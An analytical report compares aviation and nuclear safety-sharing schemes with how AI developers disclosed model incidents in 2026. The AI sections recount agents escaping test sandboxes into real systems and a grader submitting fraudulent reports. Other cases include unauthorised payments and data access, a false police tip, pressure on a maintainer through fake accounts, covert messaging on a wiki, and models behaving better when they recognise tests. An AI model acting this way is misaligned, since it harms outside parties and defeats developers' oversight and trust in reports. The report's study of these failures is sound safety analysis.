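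The FAA's own system for picking out risky encounters from radar flagged 874 near Reagan National between June 2022 and May 2025. The reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision. According to Homendy, they concentrated on whether anyone had broken a rule. That would miss the central problem at the airport, where a helicopter could be dangerously close to an airliner while both crews were following the rules.

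The failure therefore came mostly after people had reported the danger. The NTSB's statement of probable cause included the FAA's failures to regularly review helicopter routes and available data, and to act on recommendations. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Data and AI for Operational Safety* (2026) calls this wider problem "data rich and insight poor".

### The operators missing from the exchange

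The sharing programmes also left out people who could have reduced the risk. The Army was not a member of ASIAS and did not ask the FAA for data. Defence Department policy required the Army to monitor recordings from its flights, but an Army official testified that the department had declined to pay for this. Army managers therefore did not know how often their helicopters flew too high. FAA radar data later showed that 260 of 523 flights on the relevant part of Route 4 had exceeded the altitude limit at least once.

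PSA belonged to ASIAS and reviewed the programme's data every month. But it had no access to the radar figures on close encounters, and its pilots did not have to report the milder "Traffic, traffic" alerts. It considered Reagan National one of its most complex airports, mainly because of problems on the ground. An airline can therefore take part conscientiously in a sharing scheme and still not see the data it most needs.

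Helicopter operators often did not know that they had set off a warning in an airliner. Many helicopters lack the equipment that would have alerted their own pilots, and the FAA had no process for telling the operators later. When someone told one operator, it changed its procedures, which is a better result than most reports produce.

The delay made this harder. Investigators studied 366 of the stronger warnings recorded within 10 nautical miles of the airport over two years, but could confidently identify the other aircraft in only 123. Of those aircraft, 56 were helicopters, nearly all belonging to police or medical operators.

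The NTSB recommended that the FAA define what counts as a close encounter and publish a database of where they happen. It also wanted the FAA to notify everyone involved while the evidence was still available. Publishing radar data would not break any promise to pilots who report in confidence, because the FAA collects that data itself. The FAA once had a public database of near midair collisions, but it stopped adding reports in 2021 during a change of software.

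Some FAA employees also told investigators that they feared retaliation for raising safety concerns, and one would speak only after retiring. Controllers generally felt comfortable using their confidential reporting programme, which suggests that its protections worked. But it did not protect people who had to keep arguing with managers to get something changed.

### The warning before Three Mile Island

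Nuclear operators set up their own exchange after a 1979 accident that closely resembled an earlier one. On 24 September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and cooling water began to escape from the reactor system. Steam forming elsewhere in the system pushed water into one tank and raised its level, so the plant's operators mistakenly thought the system had too much water and cut back the emergency supply.

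After about 20 minutes they realised that the valve was open and closed a second valve behind it. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, so it suffered no serious damage.

Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox, which had built the reactor, saw how dangerous the mistake could have been at higher power. Joseph Kelly and Bert Dunn wrote internal memos urging the company to tell its customers not to cut off the emergency water too early. Their proposal stalled while other staff considered a possible side effect.

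On 28 March 1979 another Babcock & Wilcox reactor, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, was running at nearly full power when a relief valve stuck open. The operators also misread the water level and cut back the emergency supply. The valve stayed open for more than two hours, and about half the reactor core melted. A presidential commission led by John Kemeny investigated the accident and described the earlier event and the unsent warning.

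Rivalry between companies does not explain this failure, because the manufacturer only had to write to its own customers. Raytheon could similarly have sent its stall training syllabus to Hawker owners. A sharing scheme between operators might still have helped by letting the Davis-Besse staff warn Three Mile Island directly.

### How INPO inspects its members

Later in 1979, the industry created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the operators fund. The operators had a strong financial reason to care about each other's safety. Under US law, if the damages from an accident at one plant exceed that plant's insurance, all reactor owners contribute to the compensation. Devanney, a blogger who favours INPO over government regulation, calls this a "suicide pact". The operators also feared that another meltdown would turn the public against every plant.

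Nuclear operators also competed less directly with one another than aircraft manufacturers did. In 1979 most American utilities had a monopoly in their own area, so a plant manager in Ohio could help one in Pennsylvania without losing customers.

INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team includes staff from other plants, who may recognise a bad habit that the local staff have stopped noticing. The team watches the work, interviews staff and compares the plant with INPO's standards. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5 and keeps the rating private.

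INPO also collects reports of events at nuclear plants, sends out warnings and recommends changes. Its inspectors later check whether each plant has followed the most important recommendations. The Flight Test Safety Committee can post lessons, but it has nobody to visit companies such as Boeing or Gulfstream and find out how they responded.

Much of the pressure comes from chief executives. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reported that they meet several times a year and must attend a meeting about the plant evaluations. A chief executive whose plant has done badly has to face the others. Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, said he always knew what was going on at the company's two nuclear reactors in Michigan, but knew less about two of its coal-fired units in Ohio.

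Insurance adds to the pressure. Devanney writes on his opinion blog that a US plant would find it nearly impossible to get insured without belonging to INPO. The industry's mutual insurer does take INPO's ratings into account when it sets premiums, so a poor rating can cost a company money as well as embarrass it.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* describes the arrangement as "a form of self-regulation through peer review". Companies gave INPO enough authority to press individual members to change. The NRC still licenses and inspects the plants, so a company that ignored INPO would also have to answer to the regulator.

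### Whether INPO made plants safer

American reactors became much more reliable after the Three Mile Island meltdown in 1979. In 1980 they produced about 56% of the electricity they could have produced at full power all year, and since the early 2000s the figure has usually been around 90%. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from several per reactor each year to less than one. Since the accident, they have run for a combined 4,000-plus years without another meltdown.

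These figures show that the plants improved, but not how much INPO contributed. The NRC also tightened its rules after the accident, and operators replaced equipment and trained staff better. They had a commercial reason for this, because a reactor earns nothing during an unexpected shutdown. Every US operator joined INPO, so researchers have no non-members to compare with members.

In *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (American Nuclear Society, 2026), Place, who works for INPO, gives the utilities most of the credit and describes INPO as one of several organisations that helped.

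INPO keeps its plant ratings private, which makes independent research harder. If it released old ratings, researchers could check whether plants with poor ratings improved faster than similar plants with slightly better ones. Companies might object to the release even after a long delay, since an old rating could still embarrass them in a lawsuit. But without that comparison, it is hard to tell whether the inspections improve safety or mainly record what the plants were already doing.

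### Davis-Besse again in 2002

In March 2002, workers repairing cracked metal tubes in the lid of the Davis-Besse reactor vessel found that boric acid from leaking cooling water had eaten a hole about six inches deep in the steel lid. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick was holding back the high-pressure water. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water quickly.

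The industry already knew about both boric acid corrosion and cracking in the tubes. The NRC had warned operators about the corrosion in 1988. In 2001 inspectors found serious cracks in similar tubes at the Oconee plant in South Carolina, and the NRC asked the operators of the most vulnerable reactors to check theirs by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse, persuaded the agency to let it wait until February 2002.

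The hole had probably been growing for at least four years. On its usual schedule, INPO would have sent a team to the plant during that time, but neither its inspections nor the NRC's led the company to find the damage. INPO's strongest tools, the private rating and the meeting of chief executives, only work if inspectors recognise that a plant is in trouble.

Boric acid deposits had built up on the reactor lid, and workers had not cleaned them off completely during earlier shutdowns, so they could not inspect the steel underneath. FirstEnergy later investigated and blamed managers for putting production first and doing only the minimum that regulations required. The staff had the industry's warnings about boric acid and could see the deposits, but the company kept restarting the reactor without finding out what was beneath them.

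## What AI developers tell each other about failures

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Six of them share safety information through a private channel, and OpenAI and Anthropic have also begun publishing reports of their own models' misbehaviour. So far, the public reports have a better record of changing what competitors do. In July 2026, OpenAI's account of an accident led Anthropic to begin, within two days, checking its own tests, and Anthropic found three break-ins it had missed.

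### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

Leading AI companies launched the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit safety body, in July 2023 and still support it. In March 2025 all its members signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information with one another, after the Forum had spent about a year working out the agreement's scope and legal protections with the companies' experts and lawyers. Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, told a congressional subcommittee in *Testimony of Chris Meserole* that all six members were party to the agreement: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

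The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists what members may share:

- Weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to ignore its safety rules) and tampering with training data.
- Threats, meaning attempts to break into models or manipulate them, and who might be behind them.
- Capabilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

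Only members receive this information, and they may use it only for safety and security. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, including testing models, improving monitoring and preparing for incidents. These limits seem to forbid a company from using a competitor's weakness to win over its customers. But *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, a comment on an online forum, points out that the full agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether or how the Forum enforces it.

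Members have used the channel. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, an update from February 2026, mentions security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. The Forum also drew on the agreement to write guidance and build test data for biology and cybersecurity requests whose purpose could be harmless or dangerous. In May it credited the sharing with "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". It did not identify a company that sent a warning or a model that changed because of one.

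In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing ways to detect "adversarial distillation", in which another developer trains a model on their models' outputs without permission. The web article *Frontier Model Forum*, which relied partly on Bloomberg's reporting, says the effort was aimed at Chinese companies. Detecting adversarial distillation helps safety because, as Meserole argued, the copy gains the original's abilities without its safeguards. But the three companies were also protecting their products from common competitors, so their cooperation is weak evidence that they would tell each other about their own mistakes.

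The agreement probably covers such mistakes. An AI agent (a model that uses software and websites to carry out tasks by itself) that escaped from a test would show both a weakness and a worrying degree of autonomy. But the Forum's published examples are mostly about attackers, and it has not described a member using the channel to report its own accident.

Sharing is also limited by membership, since Elon Musk's SpaceXAI and the Chinese developers do not belong to the Forum. In February the Forum planned a trial of sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers, and in May it was still working on this. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been cooperating more closely with each other. OpenAI's policy chief said in September that the three had been in contact about safety for several weeks, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI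 Safety* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they hope to launch a standards body by early 2027.

### Testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's models and published the results in separate blog posts. They looked for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), willingness to help with misuse, attempts at self-preservation and abilities that could undermine human oversight. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models* reported that Anthropic judged OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to be at least as well aligned overall as its own models. Anthropic was more worried about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially when users asked for help with something harmful.

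A competitor makes a useful tester because it brings different tests and has no reason to be lenient. Publishing the results also let every other developer read them. But Anthropic's testers could see only how OpenAI's models behaved in Anthropic's tests, not what had gone wrong while OpenAI was training those models or using them internally, where many of the 2026 incidents took place.

The two companies do not appear to have published a second round. Independent evaluators now do some similar work from inside the companies. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, reported in October 2026 that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents. They found several new weaknesses. METR also reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August risk report. An evaluator with access to both companies might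 notice a weakness they share, but would presumably need one company's permission before telling the other.

### The report that made a competitor look

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and got into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic's response is the clearest known case of one AI developer acting on another's accident.

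Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began reviewing its own cybersecurity tests on 23 July. The same day it found signs that Claude, its AI model, might have reached the internet during tests, and stopped all such tests. By 24 July it had identified three incidents, among 141,006 test runs, in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's disclosure.

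The earliest of these incidents happened in April. The first two organisations Anthropic reached had not noticed anything, so the break-ins might have stayed hidden much longer without OpenAI's report.

The two companies' accidents had different causes. OpenAI's models had exploited a software flaw that nobody knew about. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company providing the test environment, had left a connection open. Anthropic found this fault because it checked whether any of its models had got out of a test. It would have missed the fault if it had checked only for the software flaw in OpenAI's report.

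Anthropic then added a detector, described in its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that watches for a model trying to escape from a test or unexpectedly reaching the internet. The detector blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also searched the records of other recent tests and found more environments with faulty settings, but none that had led to a break-in elsewhere.

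This is strong evidence because Anthropic recorded at the time what had prompted the review, much as Douglas's engineers did when they redesigned the DC-9. It is too early to tell whether accidents have become rarer as a result. Anthropic also urged other developers to do similar reviews, but it is unclear whether Google, Meta or SpaceXAI did so.

But Anthropic later revised its first explanation. In July the company considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. It thought Claude had arguably been reasonable to assume the real systems were part of the exercise. In a September follow-up, Anthropic called the actions misaligned. When it edited the record of one incident to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, the model still attacked. Anthropic published that record so that others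 could study it. A competitor that had read only the July account could have fixed its network settings and paid too little attention to the model's behaviour.

### OpenAI's 19 cases

OpenAI began publishing regular reports after outsiders embarrassed the company. In early September 2026, researchers and journalists revealed, before OpenAI did, that its agents had been using a German wiki as a message board. OpenAI promised a system for disclosing such cases, and on 16 September it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with reports on six kinds of misbehaviour.

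The system is voluntary. Forlini's *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Fortune, 2026) pointed out that OpenAI can still keep cases to itself. OpenAI has acknowledged that the industry has no common standard for such disclosures, and hopes to develop one with other developers, researchers and regulators.

By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported that most had happened in May or June and that OpenAI had found or disclosed them only months later. In one case, on 26 June, a model made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it. OpenAI discovered this in September and published it in October.

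The most recent case came to light much faster. On 6 October, a model that OpenAI uses to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings, and OpenAI disclosed this within ten days. By then, the company had extended its monitoring to all its tests and to all training in which it rewards models for their results. That may be why it caught the problem sooner, though a single case is weak evidence.

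The reports are fairly detailed and quote the reasoning a model wrote as it worked. OpenAI marked two of the four cases it added that week as "critical". In one of these, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission. OpenAI did not name the website, but it disclosed that the automated grader checking the model's work had not consistently marked the behaviour as wrong. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, has argued that graders that miss cheating end up rewarding it, so the model cheats more.

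The remark about the grader is probably the most useful part for a competitor. Other developers use automated graders too, and they could test whether theirs make the same mistake without knowing anything else about OpenAI's model.

No other developer appears to have said publicly that it changed anything because of the 19 cases. Anthropic announced that it was suspending live internet access in its internal tests, and a week later OpenAI reported that it had blocked its models from the live internet during training and testing. The two companies may have influenced each other, or each may have drawn the obvious conclusion from its own accidents.

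The number of cases is also a poor measure of how well OpenAI's models behave, because OpenAI decides which cases to publish and finds more when it looks harder. A developer that never checked its old test records would have nothing to disclose and could look safer than OpenAI.

### Anthropic's October report and the British test

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes cases in which Claude ran commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, obtained restricted data or worked around the limits of a web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

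Disclosure was slow in at least one case. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, and Anthropic disclosed this publicly more than two months later.

Anthropic gave less detail than usual and did not name the organisations, partly because they had asked it not to and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. These are sensible reasons that have nothing to do with competition, but the missing detail leaves other developers with only a general idea of what to look for. They could search their own records for the same kinds of behaviour, but they could not easily recreate Anthropic's cases to test their own models. No other developer is known to have changed anything because of the report.

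The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had an accident of its own during a test in July. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it. The institute found that no harm had resulted, and it published a detailed analysis, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, in October. The basic facts had come out earlier, since policy researchers were discussing an incident of this kind in mid-September.

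The institute also replayed the scenario with changes, a step few of the other disclosures included. Telling the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test did not make it attack less often. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but their output also stated more often that they were being tested. Some of the improvement may therefore be a response to being tested, which would not necessarily carry over to real use.

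Anthropic published its own assessment of the incident the same month, so readers could compare its account with the institute's. That is rarely possible when a company investigates itself. But the institute's results apply to Claude, so a competitor would have to run the scenario on its own models to learn whether they do the same. None has announced doing so.

### What the law makes developers report

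None of these disclosures depended on the new laws on reporting AI incidents. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The European Union's AI Act similarly requires developers of the most capable models to report incidents, and a voluntary code of practice adds deadlines for those reports. Most large developers signed the code in 2025, but Meta declined.

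| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | Death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model, or after its developer loses control of it; harm from a catastrophic risk; or a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely | Largely the same as in California | Death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment |
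| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; between 2 and 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Who receives it | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police in the 24-hour cases | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
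| What other developers see | Anonymous, combined information in a yearly report, starting in 2027 | The office's yearly report | Nothing routinely |

California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. If a model breaks into another company's computers without hurting anyone, the incident will usually fall below this threshold. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research institute GovAI, notes that California officials said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet it.

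OpenAI notified the EU authorities about the Hugging Face incident. But according to GovAI, the EU's rules do not require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share the lessons across the industry. If OpenAI had done only what the law required, Anthropic might never have heard enough to start its review.

GovAI wants governments to extend the duty to near misses, and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of serious cases, legal protection for companies that report early, and checks that developers have made the promised fixes. The Frontier Model Forum, by contrast, argues that voluntary channels suit near misses better, and that broad reporting duties would overwhelm regulators with minor reports. It also warns that companies will tell each other less if sharing a problem can trigger a duty to report it to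 the government.

The Forum's members are among the companies that would have to file the reports, so they would benefit from a narrow reporting duty. The Forum's warning about candour is still plausible, because aviation has had the same trouble. The FAA's compulsory hazard reports may have lost the legal protection that voluntary ones had.

The events of 2026 support GovAI on one point, because outsiders cannot see whether Forum members share any near misses through the voluntary channel. Without naming anyone, the Forum could publish how many accidents and near misses its members report to each other each year, and how many led to a change. If members reported almost none, it would be hard to argue that voluntary sharing is enough.

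The rules may soon change. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported in November that California had proposed independent monitors inside AI companies. Singapore's prime minister has suggested an international trial of incident reporting, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026).

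### What Anthropic kept from its competitors

Anthropic could publish an account of its July accidents quickly partly because the main lesson, to check test environments for an open internet connection, revealed nothing about how it builds Claude. Anthropic was much more guarded when METR studied how fast the company's research was moving.

Anthropic gave METR access to internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which METR published on 5 November. According to Hashim and colleagues, the findings suggested that AI had dramatically sped up the company's AI development. Before publication, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could accelerate other developers.

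There is a reasonable safety argument for redacting the evidence. If it showed how to speed up AI research, publishing it could make every developer move faster and leave less time for safety work. But withholding it also protects Anthropic's lead. Either motive would lead to the same redactions, so outsiders cannot tell how much each one mattered.

The Forum's private channel may not solve the problem, because it keeps information from the public but not from other members, and Anthropic's stated worry was about competitors. Rapid progress towards AI that can do its own research could count as a capability of concern, so the agreement might allow Anthropic to share the evidence. But the other members include OpenAI and Google, two of the developers that Anthropic would least want to accelerate.

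An independent reviewer can partly solve this problem. METR saw the evidence, and anyone, including Anthropic's competitors, can read its conclusion. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement because they cannot check the evidence.

The redactions do not show that Anthropic would hide an accident, since the evidence was about the pace of research. But some failures would be hard to explain without revealing how a company trains its models. To explain why its model had learned to deceive people, a developer might have to describe the training tasks and how it rewarded the results. Other developers would need those details to avoid the same mistake, but could also use them to build a more capable model. OpenAI's disclosure about its grader comes closest to such a lesson, and it reveals only that the grader was inconsistent, not how OpenAI had built it.

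## Comparing the cases and applying them to AI developers

In the table, "none" means that the organisers have not publicly described any.

| Scheme | Content | Who can see it | Legal protection | Funding | Enforcement | Best evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight test safety workshop | Talks by named speakers | Attendees; anyone online if the author agrees | None; listeners promise discretion | Fees and sponsors | None | A pilot escaped an oscillation after recalling a talk |
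| Flight test hazard database (now SAFETY NET) | Hazards and precautions | Anyone | None; reviewers removed trade secrets | NASA and the FAA, then the workshop's organisers | None | Honda's electric aircraft team consulted it |
| Manufacturers' council | Test data, methods and some events | Members; regulators on some subjects | None | Members host meetings | None | Pooled icing data narrowed a risky test |
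| Electric aircraft council | Non-proprietary talks and guides | Anyone who joins | None | A professional society | None | None |
| ASRS (aviation reports) | Reports from individuals | NASA; a selection goes public without names | Limited immunity from FAA penalties | FAA | None | The FAA changed an approach procedure after a crew's report |
| ASIAS and CAST (airline data) | Flight recordings and staff reports | Members | Agreed limits on use, even by investigators | FAA, for ASIAS | None, but analysts track results | Risk of death fell 83% in ten years, mostly before ASIAS existed |
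| INPO (nuclear) | Inspections, ratings and event reports | Operators; ratings stay private | None | Operators | Repeat inspections, peer pressure, insurance premiums | Far fewer unplanned shutdowns, while regulation also tightened |
| Frontier Model Forum | Weaknesses, threats and dangerous capabilities | Six AI companies | An agreement limits use | Members | Not public | Members report improvements without examples |
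| Public AI incident reports | Developers' accounts of misbehaviour | Anyone | None | Each developer | None | OpenAI's report led Anthropic to find three break-ins |

### What the stronger schemes have in common

The airline and nuclear schemes have paid staff who read submissions and follow them up. They also give contributors something in return. A pilot gets some protection from a fine, an airline can compare itself with its competitors, and a nuclear operator reduces the chance of paying for somebody else's accident. Companies could already read the flight test database for free, so a company that sent in a hazard analysis got nothing extra for it.

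In aviation, the people who receive reports are also separate from the people who punish. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviews nine industries and finds that few reporting systems try both to learn from accidents and to hold companies responsible for them. These aims call for opposite designs, as the FAA learned when pilots ignored its own reporting programme in 1975. INPO comes closest to combining the two aims, but it keeps its ratings private and leaves legal penalties to the regulator.

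CAST and INPO later check whether a remedy worked, but ASRS does not, so it depends on a recipient with the power and the will to act. LSE's *Why flying is safer than ever* (2018) describes a crew that could not descend in time after a late runway change. The crew reported the problem, and the FAA changed the procedure.

Yet the two best-documented cases of one company learning from another, Douglas's redesign of the DC-9 and Anthropic's review of its tests, did not depend on a permanent scheme. Both followed accidents that outsiders would probably have heard about anyway. Staffed schemes are most useful for the near misses that would otherwise stay inside a company.

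### Proposals to borrow aviation reporting for AI

Most people who want AI companies to copy aviation have ASRS in mind. The Federation of American Scientists proposed a voluntary federal reporting hub partly inspired by it. *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025), a memo from the American policy group ARI, suggested a form that requires very little detail but accepts as much as possible. It warned that databases without legal guarantees of confidentiality mostly collect incidents already reported in the news. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also used ASRS as an example when discussing reporting by developers and users.

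James Higgins, who studies aviation safety at the University of North Dakota, preferred CAST as a model. In *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety* (Higgins, 2025), he imagined a button on every AI product that would send a user's report to both the company and a shared safety body. He pointed out that airlines had agreed not to compete on safety. AI developers advertise the safety of their products, which gives them a reason to hide failures. Higgins also thought AI companies seemed to be working on safety individually, although the Frontier Model Forum's members had signed their sharing agreement seven months earlier.

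The most developed proposal came from industry in August 2026. Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) introduced the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE, which cites ASRS as a precedent. Its drafters included people from Nvidia, Cisco and Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's models had broken into the month before. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) gives the draft terms:

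- Members would report an AI system that enters someone else's system without permission, along with certain near misses, even if the system had treated the target as a simulation.
- They would keep the prompts, the record of the agent's actions and the permissions it had. An Nvidia executive compared the software that runs an agent to a flight recorder.
- They would tell the affected organisation as soon as possible and send SAFE a confidential report within four business days.
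- They would publish a preliminary account within 30 days, where appropriate, and report on repairs within 90.

SAFE offers no legal protection to companies that report. Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former UN official who once filed an ASRS report, objected in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* that the companies taking part would run SAFE and governments would only observe. He argued that ASRS works because NASA is public and has no commercial interest in the reports. He wanted SAFE to keep reports confidential but publish the lessons by default. A reader, Justin Philip Flores, doubted that lawmakers would offer AI companies the immunity that pilots get. Accascina replied that even a common record would be better than none.

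Legislators have proposed both voluntary and compulsory reporting. Senator Mark Warner's bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, would have the US standards agency, NIST, collect voluntary reports in confidence and create a public database. Rep. Nathaniel Moran's bill, described in his office's *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, would make reporting compulsory for companies that build the most advanced models. They would have to tell the Commerce Secretary about safety incidents, breaches of security and dangerous abilities in their models.

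Sean McGregor, who started a public database of AI incidents, wants figures that allow fair comparison. He told Bloomberg Government (*Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*) that people trust aviation because the government knows how safe it is per mile. AI developers could do better than flight test at producing such figures, since their computers already count test runs.

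A few authors have drawn on flight test itself, most fully Michael O'Connor, a US Space Force officer and former flight test engineer. In *The Right Stuff for AI*, O'Connor (2023) recommended testing AI on realistic tasks, considering the people who operate it, and starting well inside its expected limits before moving carefully towards them. He also wanted developers to share widely how AI fails, so that the lessons could become standards, but he did not propose a workshop, database or council to do this.

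*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) and *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) both use the example of the special certificate that experimental aircraft need before they fly. The certificate is a precedent for asking permission rather than for sharing lessons. Nobody appears to have published a plan for an AI counterpart to the Flight Test Safety Committee.

### The argument in five premises

The case for sharing lessons among AI developers assumes that:

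1. developers face common hazards;
2. a lesson from one model holds for another;
3. staff can share it without giving away a commercial advantage or a means of misuse;
4. recipients will act on it;
5. voluntary sharing is fast enough.

A weakness in one premise does not sink the whole argument, but it does narrow the kinds of lesson that are worth sharing.

### Whether developers face common hazards

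Aircraft manufacturers have hazards in common partly because regulators make them all fly the same manoeuvres, whereas AI developers choose most of their own tests, training methods and safeguards. Carnegie Mellon University's *Exploring AI incident documentation practice* (2026), a set of workshop slides, notes that AI behaviour is closely tied to a system's data, its components and where people use it. A failure at one company might therefore have no equivalent at another.

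The accidents of 2026 are good evidence against this. OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute all ran tests in which a model attacked a real system. Flores described a similar escape at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, where staff first took it for an ordinary security breach. The models and the technical faults differed, but developers give their agents much the same things, such as web access, passwords and a command line. Many also use automated graders that can reward the wrong behaviour.

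The premise is therefore fairly strong for agents that can reach live systems, but weaker for problems that come from how one company trains its models.

### Whether a lesson from one model holds for another

Flight test lessons stay valid because aerodynamics does not change between test programmes. What engineers learned about deep stalls in 1963 still applied when Canadair lost a jet to one 30 years later. Lessons about an AI model may not last as long, because its developer may replace it within months, and retraining can remove a fault or bring it back. O'Connor acknowledged this difficulty and added that an AI system can respond differently to the same input. The cause of an AI failure is also harder to establish than the angle at which a wing stalled, so the lesson may be wrong from the start.

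Lessons about a model's surroundings should last longer than lessons about its behaviour. An open internet connection in a supposedly isolated test will be as dangerous with next year's model as with this year's, and probably more dangerous if the new model is better at breaking into computers.

AI developers also have an advantage over test pilots, who cannot repeat a competitor's fatal stall in their own aircraft to see whether it would crash too. A developer that receives the scenario behind an accident can run it on its own model, perhaps the same day. SAFE is meant to make use of this by publishing reusable tests and detection rules as well as advice.

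Rare failures make this harder. Anthropic's three break-ins are about one in every 47,000 test runs. If a competitor's models broke in at the same rate, 1,000 ordinary runs would have only about a 2% chance of revealing a case, and a 95% chance would take roughly 141,000 runs. Having the exact scenario should improve those odds greatly, because most of Anthropic's runs probably gave the model no way out of the test environment. But if developers publish the scenario widely, later models may be trained on it and behave well only when they recognise it.

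### Whether staff can share it safely

A warning about stalls is of little use to anyone who wants to harm an airliner, but a detailed account of how an agent got past its monitor could help somebody else do the same. A report on a jailbreak may contain the jailbreak. Some reports would also reveal how a company trains its models.

Often, though, the useful part is short and harmless. Anthropic did not need the details of OpenAI's software flaw to check its own tests. A company could publish the check that others should make and give the method only to those who have to fix something. Accascina suggested that any exceptions to publication should be narrow, documented, open to review and temporary, and that the company involved should not be the only judge of what is safe to release. The last condition matters because a company can easily present an embarrassing finding as a security concern.

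Removing names will not protect a company much, because a Frontier Model Forum member reading an anonymous report would have only five other companies to suspect. The manufacturers' council, which has eight members, does not seem to rely on anonymity. Its members know each other and fit into one weekly call, and the leading AI developers are few enough to do the same. But in such a small group, each absence leaves a large gap. SpaceXAI and the Chinese developers are outside the Forum, so companies that need a lesson can miss it even when every member receives it.

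### Whether recipients will act

Test pilots and the engineers who fly with them can die if they ignore a warning. An AI engineer who leaves an agent running overnight does not face that danger, and any harm is more likely to fall on a stranger whose website or computer the agent reaches. This is probably the biggest difference between the two professions, because fear for one's own safety is the most dependable reason to read about other people's accidents. O'Connor conceded that software failures had so far rarely killed anyone, and that technology companies tolerate more risk than flight testers do.

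Personal danger alone is not enough, however. The G650 had stalled twice before the fatal flight, and the managers who could have paused the programme were not on board. Nuclear operators act on each other's lessons partly because an accident at one plant can cost all of them money. AI developers have a weaker version of this motive, since a serious accident at one company could bring new rules for everyone. That motive might also tempt them to keep an accident quiet.

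Anthropic's response in July shows that a developer will sometimes act within days. It is only one case, and the company had an obvious reason to worry that its own models had done the same thing.

Independent investigators could find out how often recipients do nothing, but AI has no equivalent of the NTSB. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) points out that public AI incident databases imitate aviation's but lack its investigators, and cover many unrelated industries. *Beyond Training* (2026) summarises Chatzipanagiotis's proposal to separate reporting from liability in the EU's AI rules and set up independent investigators. It warns that without this separation, companies tend to suppress reports or regulators to politicise them.

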